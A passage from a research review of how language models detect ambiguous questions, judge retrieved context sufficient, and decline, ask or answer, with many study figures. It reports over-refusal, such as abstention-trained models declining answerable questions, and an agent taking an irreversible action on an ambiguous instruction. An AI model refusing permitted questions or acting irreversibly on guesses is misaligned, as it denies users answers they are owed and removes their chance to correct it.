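Their figures allow a more favourable interpretation. Accuracy averaged over both classes rose with passages for nine of the ten models, and the overall mean rose from 56 to 60 per cent. With passages, GPT-4o flagged 18 percentage points fewer of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 26 points fewer of the unambiguous ones. Some of this could happen if a model became less willing to flag any question. But passages that all agree on one answer are also fair evidence that a question is clear, and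 a model is right to treat them that way. The passages may also have left out some readings. According to In and colleagues, a single search covered every reading for only about a third of ambiguous questions. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to give a model passages for one reading, then for several, and compare its verdicts.

### Which kinds of ambiguity models miss

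Su and Cardie sorted ambiguities into seven categories:

- *Temporal*: the question leaves out the time, as in "Who was the president?"
- *Identity*: several people or things share a name.
- *Version*: a work exists in several forms, such as the three films of *Annie*.
- *Scope*: the question doesn't fix the level of detail. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent, a front or a single battle.
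- *Semantic*: the wording has more than one meaning.
- *Locale*: the answer depends on the country, as a broadcast date might.
- *Other*: anything else.

They then took the ambiguous questions that each model had judged correctly, had GPT-5 sort the model's explanations into these categories, and compared the results with human explanations. Almost all the models cited identity too often and scope much too rarely. Wen and colleagues similarly found that missing scope rarely prompted a clarifying question, but their "scope" also included period and place, which count here as temporal and locale. Questions with unclear scope in the narrower sense are also the most doubtful cases of ambiguity. For example, a single reply can say that the fighting was mostly in Europe, especially on the Western Front, and name the main battles.

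### Whether the prompt creates the recognition

Prompts that ask about ambiguity make models more likely to call any question ambiguous, and this accounts for much of their effect. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) scored models on detecting ambiguity in short factual questions, using F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Qwen2.5-14B scored 3.7 out of 100 with an ordinary question-answering prompt and 45.3 when the prompt gave instructions about ambiguity. The older LLaMA-2-7B rose from 2.8 to 49.7, but it no longer identified any unambiguous question correctly, and a detector that flags every question also scores 49.7. Qwen's improved score is lower than that, although the model still recognised many unambiguous questions.

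A better test is to look at what models write when nobody has mentioned ambiguity. *Ambig-DS* (2026) does this for data-science agents by checking their written reasoning separately from their final answers. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged the ambiguity in its reasoning in 64 per cent of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2 per cent and GPT-5.4 Nano in none. On another set, the agents hardly ever acknowledged it. Even when they did, their final answers generally didn't invite the user to choose differently. Gemini 3 Flash therefore often noticed the ambiguity without telling the user, as Su and Cardie suggest.

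Models can also recognize ambiguity to varying degrees. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three models that had to place pieces according to another player's instructions. All three asked more questions when their own beliefs were spread over more possibilities, but the effect was too weak to make them ask reliably.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also check a model's internal activity, rather than its answers, for signs that it recognises an ambiguous question. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a simple classifier can tell ambiguous from unambiguous questions using the activity of only a few of a model's neurons. The researchers then altered the activity of these neurons on questions the models had always answered directly. With 100 neurons altered, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 58.2 per cent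 of the questions, Mistral 7B on 38.4 per cent and Gemma 7B on 28.8 per cent.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, examine a related gap in more detail, using questions that are impossible instead of ambiguous. One of them asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and a model may still reply that it is 0. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text internally as a long vector. Du and Hu recorded this vector before the reply began, for answerable prompts and for impossible ones. They removed the variation that answerable prompts have in common, such as topic and phrasing, and calculated the direction from one group's average to the other's:

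d = (μ_U − μ_A) / ‖μ_U − μ_A‖

Here μ_U is the average vector for the impossible prompts and μ_A is the average for the answerable ones. A new prompt's score measures how closely its vector points along d, and a higher score means the prompt is more like the impossible ones. In eleven open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, an impossible prompt scored higher than an answerable one about 94 per cent of the time.

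The models therefore had usable information that something was wrong before they generated any text. To see why this information so often had no effect, Du and Hu compared d with the direction that governs refusals of harmful requests. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.087. They call this a routing failure because the signal exists but doesn't reach the trained mechanism for refusing. When they added d to Mistral-7B's internal state, the model treated answerable prompts as invalid more often, and when they subtracted it, the model answered impossible prompts more often. The effect was 33 to 44 points larger than with a random direction. In the other three models they tested this way, the effect was weaker or appeared only in some conditions.

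It is uncertain how far this carries over to retrieval systems, because a vague question about leave, unlike an undefined cotangent, breaks no formal rule. The closest case in the study used questions whose answers were missing from an accompanying passage. The models almost never said that the answer was missing, and adding d changed their behaviour by only 4 to 24 points. The result is still relevant to the cause. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for hiding their doubts, but Du and Hu found that the signal was already present, and already separate from refusal, before the models were trained to follow instructions.

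### Whether the questions needed asking

A model may be right to answer an ambiguous question from AmbigQA without asking for clarification. If users ask when the Harry Potter film came out, the answer "It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November" covers both dates they might mean. Min and colleagues designed the task around such answers because they thought a clarifying question would only prolong the user's search. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) took the opposite view and paired 5,653 of the ambiguous questions with clarifying questions.

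Several researchers also distrust the labels. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle largely avoided the dataset because its workers applied inconsistent thresholds and searched Wikipedia for distinctions finer than most users would draw. Lee and colleagues relabelled part of it more strictly, counting a question as ambiguous only if its answers can't all be true under one interpretation. The dataset calls "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" ambiguous because the workers found a peak, a state and a country. All three describe the same place, so Lee and colleagues count the question as unambiguous.

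Of the 1,679 questions they kept, they relabelled 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way, which left 414 ambiguous. The original labels must therefore have marked 605 as ambiguous (414 + 206 − 15), and about a third of those (34 per cent) were changed. Some of the 414 could still be given a combined answer. For example, one sentence can say that *The Simpsons* first aired as short cartoons in 1987 and as a prime-time series in 1989.

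The rate of clarifying questions would be low even if this objection were correct. Suppose that a third of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions were really unambiguous, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions only about the others. Its rate on those would still be only 7.4 per cent (4.9 / 0.66), and GPT-4.1's would be under half of one per cent.

The published rates don't show how many of the direct answers failed to give users what they needed. GPT-5 nano's categories did not include replies that covered several readings or stated an assumption, so such a reply would count as a plain answer, just like a silent guess.

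Newer models can at least give combined answers. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer, its lists scored an average F1 of 68.5 per cent on 100 questions with carefully corrected labels, compared with 23.4 per cent for the small Qwen3-4B. On 1,000 questions with the original labels, GPT-5.5 scored only 46.9 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference largely to errors in those labels. Because GPT-5.5 was told to list the answers, these scores don't show how often it would do so unprompted.

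### The models of 2026

All the models in Su and Cardie's main results are at least a generation old. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions from the same dataset. They turned 1,142 ambiguous questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading. In each conversation, a simulated user had that reading in mind, corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. The newer models still generally answered straight away when the instructions didn't mention that a question might be ambiguous.

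Dutta and colleagues call a conversation clean if the model makes no wrong assumption and asks no repeated or irrelevant question. GPT-5.4 managed this in 31.8 per cent of conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in 30.5 per cent. A model that always answered for one reading and never asked would reach at most about 31.3 per cent (1,142 / 3,649), so on this measure the two models did about as well as a system that always guesses could. However, the study counts a reply listing several readings as a series of guesses, so it gives no credit for combined answers that might have satisfied the user.

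When instructed to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, GPT-5.4 cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the share of clean conversations dropped to 24.6 per cent. The model sometimes asked for confirmation even after working out what the user meant. GPT-4.1 similarly overreacted in the judging task, flagging half of the unambiguous questions as ambiguous when prompted to look for ambiguity.

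The same two errors occur when models carry out tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a chart record without asking a question, even though the instruction was grammatically incomplete where a detail was missing. Claude Opus made both errors. Given an ambiguous instruction, it carried out one irreversible action but withheld two others. In another case, it delayed a harmless action to ask an unnecessary question.

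## When the retrieved documents do not settle the answer

A retrieval system can check whether the documents it found are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined this check, automated it, and used it to analyse model errors, mainly those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2. All four models are now several generations old, and later studies have revised one of the paper's best-known findings, that models decline less often once they have documents. The definition is still in use, but it counts documents as sufficient for some ambiguous questions.

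### What makes context sufficient

For a question Q and retrieved context C, the definition is

C is sufficient for Q ⇔ some answer A′ exists that is plausible for Q, given C

A plausible answer is one of the right kind that follows from the passages. For example, the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place. The answer does not have to be true, so the context still counts as sufficient if a passage gives the wrong birthplace.

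An older check, entailment, tests whether the passages support the known correct answer. If they do, the context is also sufficient, but the reverse is not always true. Joren and colleagues describe a case in which two people share a name, and the benchmark's answer concerns one of them while the passages describe the other. The entailment test fails, but the context can still be sufficient because the passages answer the question for somebody of that name. The researchers accepted this mismatch because a live system has no answer key to test against.

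Retrieved passages can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory. The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent links between them. If one passage shows that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader still can't tell where Bob was born unless another passage shows that all her children were born there.

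To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues had a language model, which they call an autorater, label the passages for each question as sufficient or insufficient. They tested several autoraters on 115 cases that people had labelled, 63 of them as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93.0 per cent of the time when given one worked example and 87.0 per cent without it. FLAMe, a smaller model with 24 billion parameters, matched 87.8 per cent. Two methods that need the correct answer did worse, with an entailment model matching 82.6 per cent and a simple search for the answer's text matching 80.9 per cent. With only 115 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the best result runs from about 87 to 96 per cent, so its lead over the next two is uncertain.

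### Two people called Mia

Joren and colleagues consider two ambiguous cases. In the first, the user asks "What sport does Mia play?" and the passages mention a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They label this context sufficient because it contains the answer whichever Mia the user means. In the second, the user asks which country Ali lives in, and the passage says only that Ali lives in Paris. They label this context insufficient because Paris could be in France or in Texas. It would become sufficient if another passage mentioned that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

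A better document could supply Ali's country, but only the user can say which Mia they mean. The definition requires only that some plausible answer exist, not that it be unique. The question about Mia has two plausible answers, so a system that replies "basketball" without comment passes the check.

The remark on Mia is hard to reconcile with the rule it illustrates, that the context must be able to disambiguate the question. The passages distinguish the two Mias but don't show which one the user meant. In an earlier version of the paper, the two examples (both about a man called Bob) appeared under each other's headings, which suggests that ambiguous questions were hard to tell apart from ambiguous documents.

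The autorater did not always follow the Mia example either. It labelled the context insufficient for a benchmark question about the spouse of "a cast member" of *King of the Mountain*. Joren and colleagues explain that neither the question nor the passages specify which spouse to name. The same reasoning would make the context for Mia insufficient. Whether the context for an ambiguous question counts as sufficient therefore depends partly on how the rater applies the definition. The 93 per cent accuracy is an average over all kinds of question, not just ambiguous ones.

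The leave question from the constructed example would probably be labeled "sufficient". If the search returns the handbook passages for London, Berlin and Boston, the case is the same as Mia's, with three answers instead of two. If it returns only the London passage, "28 days" is a plausible answer. A careful rater might notice that the answer depends on an unstated location, since the Gemini rater's prompt includes an instruction to consider implicit assumptions. But labeling the case "sufficient" would not be an error under the definition.

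A stricter test would require the passages to give the same answer under every plausible reading of the question. The Mia and leave questions would both fail it, but so would many questions that need no clarification, such as the one about where fighting happened in the First World War. The system would also need a list of plausible readings before it could apply the test. Rashtchian, one of the paper's authors, told VentureBeat that the model itself should recognise an underspecified or ambiguous question instead of "blindly copying from the context". Models rarely recognised such questions in the experiments by Su and Cardie.

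### Whether retrieval makes models decline less

Joren and colleagues report that three models abstained less often with retrieval than without it. The abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 100 to 18.6 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that any context may make a model more confident, so that it answers wrongly where it would otherwise have declined.

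The falls alone do not show this, because retrieval also makes more questions answerable. Gemini's 100 per cent comes from FreshQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers change over time, and declining them without documents is reasonable. The autorater judged the context sufficient for 77.4 per cent of the FreshQA questions. A system that declined exactly when its documents fell short would therefore have abstained on 22.6 per cent, only four points more than Gemini did. (Claude's 52 per cent can't come from the same benchmark, since its FreshQA scores with retrieval imply about 64 per cent correct answers, so the three falls are not comparable with one another.)

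A fall in abstention is hard to interpret without knowing whether correct or wrong answers replaced it. According to the earlier version of the paper, Llama 3.1 8B abstained less with retrieval and correctly answered most of the questions it no longer declined. On Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, abstention fell by 22.8 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 16.8 points and wrong ones by 6.0. On HotPotQA, abstention fell by 16.6 points, correct answers rose by 18.0, and wrong answers fell slightly.

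The evidence against Gemma 2 is stronger. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly without context and 66.1 per cent wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions for which the search fell short, and these may be harder. But their difficulty could explain a rise to 45 per cent at most. That limit comes from FreshQA, the dataset with the smallest share of such questions (22.6 per cent), and assumes that every error without context fell on them (10.2 / 0.226). So for this model, insufficient context did produce wrong answers.

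A cleaner test keeps only questions that remain unanswerable after the search. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built such a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. They gave 27 models the wiki as it stood in March 2025 and asked 300 questions about things added later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without retrieval (the correct figure is 4), but with retrieval it said that it lacked the information. The researchers counted only such admissions as correct, not claims that the item does not exist. A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations (13 of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning).

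Two other studies found that models declined more with retrieval, but for a worse reason. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant tested on two Qwen models. When the right abstract was not among the five retrieved, the models tended to treat the information as unavailable and did not try to answer from memory. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave the small Qwen2.5-7B ten irrelevant passages per question.

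| Study | Model | Questions or passages | Abstention without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mixed | 84.1% | 52% |
| | GPT-4o | Mixed | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mixed | 100% | 18.6% |
| Thakur and colleagues | Average of 40 configurations | Unanswerable questions only | 17.1% | 56.4% |
| *MuninAI* | Qwen3.6 | Research queries | 22.6% | 74.9% |
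| | Qwen3.8 | Research queries | 4.0% | 49.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Irrelevant passages only | 2.7% | 36.3% |

Whether retrieval makes a model abstain more or less seems to depend on how often it abstains without documents. Gemini already abstained 100 per cent of the time, so its rate could not rise, whereas the models in *DeclineCraft* rarely abstained without documents, so theirs could. Retrieval therefore does not always reduce abstention, and with current models a single search more often increases it.

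More abstention is not always better, however. In the *MuninAI* tests, both Qwen models scored lower with retrieval than without it. Qwen2.5-7B declined 35.5 per cent of the questions it could have answered from memory. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that it declined about 37 per cent of those it could not. Its refusals depended on the poor passages and hardly at all on whether it could answer from memory.

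### Passages on the right topic

Models also decline less often when the inadequate passages closely match the question. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, took quiz questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer unaided and added one unhelpful document to each. The model declined 97.6 per cent of the time when the document was random, but only 61.8 per cent when it was on a similar subject. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 29.7 per cent. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports the same pattern for legal questions. Models declined 95 per cent of them when given random passages, but only 74 to 77 per cent when a search engine had chosen related passages that lacked the answer.

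Passages retrieved for a vague question are usually on the right topic and often contain an answer. In *DeclineCraft*, the passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so a model could detect that copper was missing. The London passage on leave has no visible gap, so the improvement in *DeclineCraft* may not carry over to vague questions.

Instructing a model to stay within the documents helps with some gaps in them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models three-part questions and material that often covered only one or two of the parts. A yes-or-no sufficiency label would mark such material insufficient, even though it answers part of the question. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 per cent. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material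 and point out what it did not cover cut these rates to zero and 6 per cent.

The errors that remained were mostly overstatements. For example, according to the material, most degree programmes require an English test score of 6.5, but a model replied that the required score is 6.5. A stronger judging model found errors of this kind in 17 and 19 per cent of the covered parts, though the pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person. Turning a handbook's "employees in London get 28 days" into "you get 28 days" is a similar mistake, because it drops the condition.

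In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible but wrong answer had replaced the right one. Instructions to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Under the definition by Joren and colleagues, a misleading passage of this kind is sufficient because it supports an answer of the right kind. A passage about the wrong reading of a vague question is true, but it gives the model just as little reason to abstain.

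### Right answers from insufficient passages

A system could simply decline whenever the autorater finds the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against this, because the larger models answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly. The models already knew some of the answers from training, which the researchers believe is the main reason. But some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents, and they list several other explanations:

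- A yes-or-no question gives a guesser an even chance, and a question about which of two bands has more members is similar.
- The passages may supply one fact while the model remembers another. For one question, the passages named the actresses in a film, and the model had to know which role one of them had played on television.
- The autorater may have been wrong, or the model may have managed a long chain of reasoning that the autorater did not credit.
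- The model may have guessed which reading of an ambiguous question the benchmark had in mind, as with the spouse of a cast member.

The paper does not report how often each explanation applied, so the share of lucky guesses at the intended reading is unknown. The overall rate also varies with the questions. On 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, which the researchers chose for their difficulty, the five models tested were right only 8 to 23 per cent of the time and declined 50 to 73 per cent.

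If a benchmark records only one answer per question, a system can get full marks by guessing which reading of the question was intended. If London staff wrote the test set for the leave question, the reply "28 days" would score 95 per cent, and the score would measure how well the system's default matches what the test writers meant.

### Declining below a threshold

Sufficiency alone is too crude a rule, so Joren and colleagues combined it with the model's confidence in its own answer. Their method has four steps.

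1. The model answers the question and its confidence is estimated. For open models, the researchers drew 20 answers and had the model judge five times whether the answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each.
2. FLAMe labels the context as sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, turns the two signals into one score. Written as the estimated probability that the answer is right, it is

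score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficiency))

4. The system gives its answer if the score is above a chosen threshold and declines otherwise.

Moving the threshold trades coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, against selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose that 60 of every 100 employees asking about leave name their city and 40 don't. Answering everyone gives 60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.475 = 76 correct answers, so coverage is 100 per cent and selective accuracy is 76 per cent. Declining the 40 vague questions raises selective accuracy to 95 per cent and cuts coverage to 60 per cent. Of the 40 people who then get no answer, 21 would have received a wrong one and 19 a right one. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

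Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. The gain varied with the share of questions the system answered. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA, the gain was over 5 per cent when the system answered about 70 per cent of the questions. For Gemma on the same benchmark, it exceeded 10 per cent, but only at the strictest thresholds. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where it answered only 18.4 per cent of the questions correctly and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues think Gemma made so many errors there that low confidence already identified most of them.

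The method has a weakness with vague questions. FLAMe accepts only short texts, so the researchers split the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (word fragments) and counted the whole context as sufficient if any one chunk was. The context therefore passes if one chunk answers one reading of the question, and FLAMe may never receive two readings together. If the model is also confident, the score will be high.

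Better signals would not solve the problem, because neither the question nor the passages identify the employee's city. Employees in London and Boston who type the same words get the same score, apart from random variation, so the system either answers both or declines both, whatever the threshold. A threshold can make the system decline the leave question, but it can't make the answers to that question more accurate.

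A threshold can also make a system decline too many questions when the passages are poor. Zhou and colleagues set one for Qwen2.5-7B with ten irrelevant passages per question, and the system declined 77.0 per cent of the questions the model could have answered from memory. They then added a step that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If the model seems able to answer from memory, the system relies on that, and applies the threshold only when neither source seems to help. Wrongly declined questions fell to 28.2 per cent, and the share of replies that were either correct or properly declined rose from 43.7 to 52.3 per cent.

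### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The threshold method needs a second model at run time. Joren and colleagues also tried training small models to decline directly. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with their correct answers, then repeated the training with "I don't know" in place of 400 of the answers. They chose the 400 at random in one version and from questions with insufficient context in another.

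On Musique, the untrained model declined 11.8 per cent of questions and answered 59.4 per cent wrongly. After the version of training aimed at insufficient context, it declined only 2.2 per cent and answered 74.8 per cent wrongly. When trained with no "I don't know" examples, the model never declined, so including 400 of them had some effect, but not enough to offset the other 1,600 examples. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears only in the earlier version of the paper, also declined less after each kind of training. The researchers called the approach "Not a good solution" in slides for the ICLR conference.

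The design may explain part of the failure. The researchers drew the 2,000 HotPotQA training questions from a set in which about 56 per cent had insufficient context, so roughly 1,100 of them would have had the same problem. Only 400 received the new answer, so the model was also trained to answer some 700 similar questions. The researchers then kept whichever version of the trained model gave the most correct answers, which gives no credit for declining.

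Later training methods make models decline more often, including on questions they should answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of a small Qwen model trained to abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 per cent for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones. Two other models trained to abstain showed the same trade-off, and none of the three clearly improved on the best balance achieved by models without this training. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse questions outside its knowledge. When given irrelevant passages, the trained model declined 67.8 per cent of the questions it knew the answers to, up from 35.5 per cent before training. Some models decline too often even without such training. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found models declining when the documents contained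 the answer, especially small models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" is also the wrong approach for questions like the one about leave. A model has to recognise why it is uncertain before it can choose between declining, searching again and asking. Ren, Wang and colleagues tested 18 leading models on this in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* and found that even the best struggled to tell an ambiguous question from a gap in their own knowledge.

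Google has since built the sufficiency check into a product, which Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*. When the check finds something missing, the system searches again instead of declining or asking the user. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system runs a second search, which finds that information. Another search could also establish which Paris Ali lives in, but not which Mia the user meant.

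## More searching, less declining

Google's system searches again when it finds a gap in the documents. This may do harm when the question is vague, because each search can return more material that looks like an answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested how search affects whether a model declines to answer. They gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and ran every model with and without a search tool. Each search returned three 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model could search zero to ten times per question.

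### Matched questions

The question set, called OverSearchQA, has three categories of unanswerable question:

- *Answer unknown* (146 questions) covers future events and unsolved problems, as in "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- *False premise* (192 questions) covers mistaken assumptions, as in "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- *Underspecified context* (256 questions) covers ambiguous questions and missing details, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could be Tbilisi or Atlanta.

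All the questions come from existing datasets. The researchers checked them by hand and removed any that a search might now answer. For example, one dataset labels a question about when a television character died as unanswerable, but only because the character was still alive when the question was written.

A model that declines everything would score perfectly on these questions, so each category also has an equal number of answerable ones. The researchers wanted the two halves to differ only in whether an answer exists. Some of the source datasets supplied close counterparts, such as "What is the capital of the country of Georgia?" For the rest, the researchers used an embedding model to find the 30 most similar questions in three standard benchmarks and kept those of roughly similar length. The two halves are alike in topic and length overall, but not every vague question has an exact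 counterpart. In the underspecified category, 79 of the 256 answerable questions came from the standard benchmarks.

GPT-4o-mini graded the replies. On unanswerable questions, it gave credit for "I don't know", a clarifying question, a correction of the false premise, or a reply that covered several perspectives. The study calls all of these abstention. A person who checked 100 of the grades agreed with 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had given credit where the person would not, so the published rates are probably slightly too high.

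### A small fall and a large gap

With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, and the share of unanswerable questions on which models declined or asked fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0 and 12.8 per cent, which are equivalent to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

About half of the loss comes from one small model. Hermes3-3B declined or asked on 60.8 per cent of unanswerable questions without search and on 27.5 per cent with it. A fall of 33.3 points in one model out of nine lowers the average by 3.7 points. The other eight models fell by only 2.5 points on average, from 52.7 to 50.2 per cent, and one of them, Kimi-K2, rose slightly. (The paper prints 54.7 per cent as the average without search, but the rates it lists for the nine models average 53.6. On that figure the whole fall is 5.9 points, and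 Hermes3-3B supplies nearly two thirds of it.)

| Category | Declined or asked, nine models: without search | With search | Eight models, leaving out Hermes3-3B: without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Underspecified context | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

A test with live web search gives firmer evidence that the fall is real. It covered six of the models, excluding Hermes3-3B. These six declined or asked on 52.5 per cent of unanswerable questions without search, 50.2 per cent with Wikipedia and 46.5 per cent with the live web. Each model's rate was 4 to 8 points lower with the web than without search. Some of this drop may come from the grading, because GPT-4o-mini was told to give no credit to replies that express doubt but continue searching or answering, and this rule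 mostly affects the runs with search.

For vague questions, though, the effect of search matters less than how rarely the models declined or asked without it. They did so on only 27.7 per cent of underspecified questions, roughly 40 points below the other two categories. The average model answered about 185 of these 256 questions without search and about 200 with it.

The same category had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, at 73.8 per cent without search, compared with 50.8 per cent for false premise and 40.7 per cent for answer unknown. This may explain why models usually answer vague questions confidently. A model asked for the capital of Georgia can reply with Tbilisi or Atlanta, but it has no answer to give when asked who won a World Cup that has not taken place.

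However, the underspecified questions include clinical cases from a benchmark, items from a synthetic reasoning test and everyday questions, and the paper does not report results for each source separately. The rate for the kind of question employees use a handbook to answer could be higher or lower than 27.7 per cent.

### What a search adds to a vague question

In some of the replies, search led the model to answer a question it would otherwise have asked the user to clarify. One question was "Who was playing when the shooting started?" Without search, Llama-3.2-3B replied that there had been many shootings and asked which one the user meant. With search, it looked up one set of passages and answered that the band Damageplan was playing, at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, in December 2004. The search had found a real shooting that fit the question, and the passage about it may be accurate,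 but nothing in the question indicated that the user meant that one.

Another question was who won rookie of the year at "mama 2021", a Korean music awards ceremony. Without search, Qwen3-235B answered that the ceremony has no such award. After four searches, it named LaMelo Ball, a basketball player who had won the NBA's rookie of the year award.

In a third, less clear-cut case, the user asked how long "we" had been at war. Without search, GPT-4o-mini asked which war the user meant. With search, it listed four recent conflicts and when each had begun or escalated. Xie and colleagues present this as a failure, although their grading instructions allow credit for covering several perspectives. The list might have been useful to a user in one of the countries involved, but the model still guessed which wars were relevant instead of asking. Similarly, in Su and Cardie's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku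 asked for clarification on fewer ambiguous questions when it had passages.

### From no searches to nineteen

The researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini use its own search tool and raised the limit in steps from 0 to 19 searches. The share of unanswerable questions on which it declined or asked fell from 52.3 to 46.3 per cent. Accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off. Judging by the figures, accuracy ended near 74 per cent, up from 62.5 per cent without search.

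They also measured what the searching cost, using tokens per correctness:

TPC = total cost of all replies / number of correct replies

where the cost of one reply is

tokens generated + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

A correct reply is either a right answer or a justified abstention. Suppose a model replies to ten questions, generating 200 tokens, reading 800 and searching once for each. The tokens read count as 200 and the search as 500, so each reply totals 200 + 200 + 500 = 900. If six of the ten replies are correct, the TPC is 9,000 / 6 = 1,500.

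For o4-mini, the number of tokens per correct reply (TPC) rose from 722 without search to 4,661 with a limit of three searches and 9,120 with a limit of nineteen. Accuracy averaged over both halves of the question set went from 57.4 to 60.9 and then 60.1 per cent. Raising the limit from three to nineteen therefore roughly doubled the TPC without improving overall accuracy. OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini had a far higher TPC, at about 38,900.

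The measure has two weaknesses. First, the weight of 500 for a search does not match the prices quoted in the paper. At 5 dollars per thousand searches and 60 cents per million generated tokens, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, so the TPC understates the cost of searching. Second, it treats a right answer and a justified refusal as equally valuable, so gains in one can hide losses in the other. An organisation that would rather give no answer than a wrong one should look at the two rates separately.

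In the Wikipedia tests, the models searched much less than the limit of ten allowed. On questions they handled correctly, six of the models averaged 0.62 searches, when about 0.36 would have been enough. Many replies counted as "with search" therefore came from models that had the tool but didn't use it, which may be one reason the average fall was small.

Newer models also decline less often as they keep searching, although the first search makes them decline more. In DeclineCraft, the test built on the Minecraft wiki, correct abstention dropped from 56.4 per cent after one search to 46.4 per cent when Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more rounds. The drop was significant in 30 of the 40 configurations, and none showed a significant rise. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. For instance, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question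 about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further rounds it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

Part of the cause may be the amount of text rather than the repeated searching. Thakur and colleagues also varied how many passages a single search returned to eight of the models. Going from one passage to ten lowered correct abstention from 58.5 to 49.9 per cent on average and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 54.7 to 72.2 per cent. The extra passages were well worth having for clear questions, but none of the questions tested was vague.

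Agents rarely use extra rounds to ask the user more questions. Deng and colleagues limited agents to 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and the agents could use each round to search, ask or answer. On a sample of 50 ambiguous questions, GPT-5 asked the user an average of 1.14 times per question with the lowest limit and 1.90 times with the highest. Claude Sonnet 4's average rose from 0.16 to 0.78.

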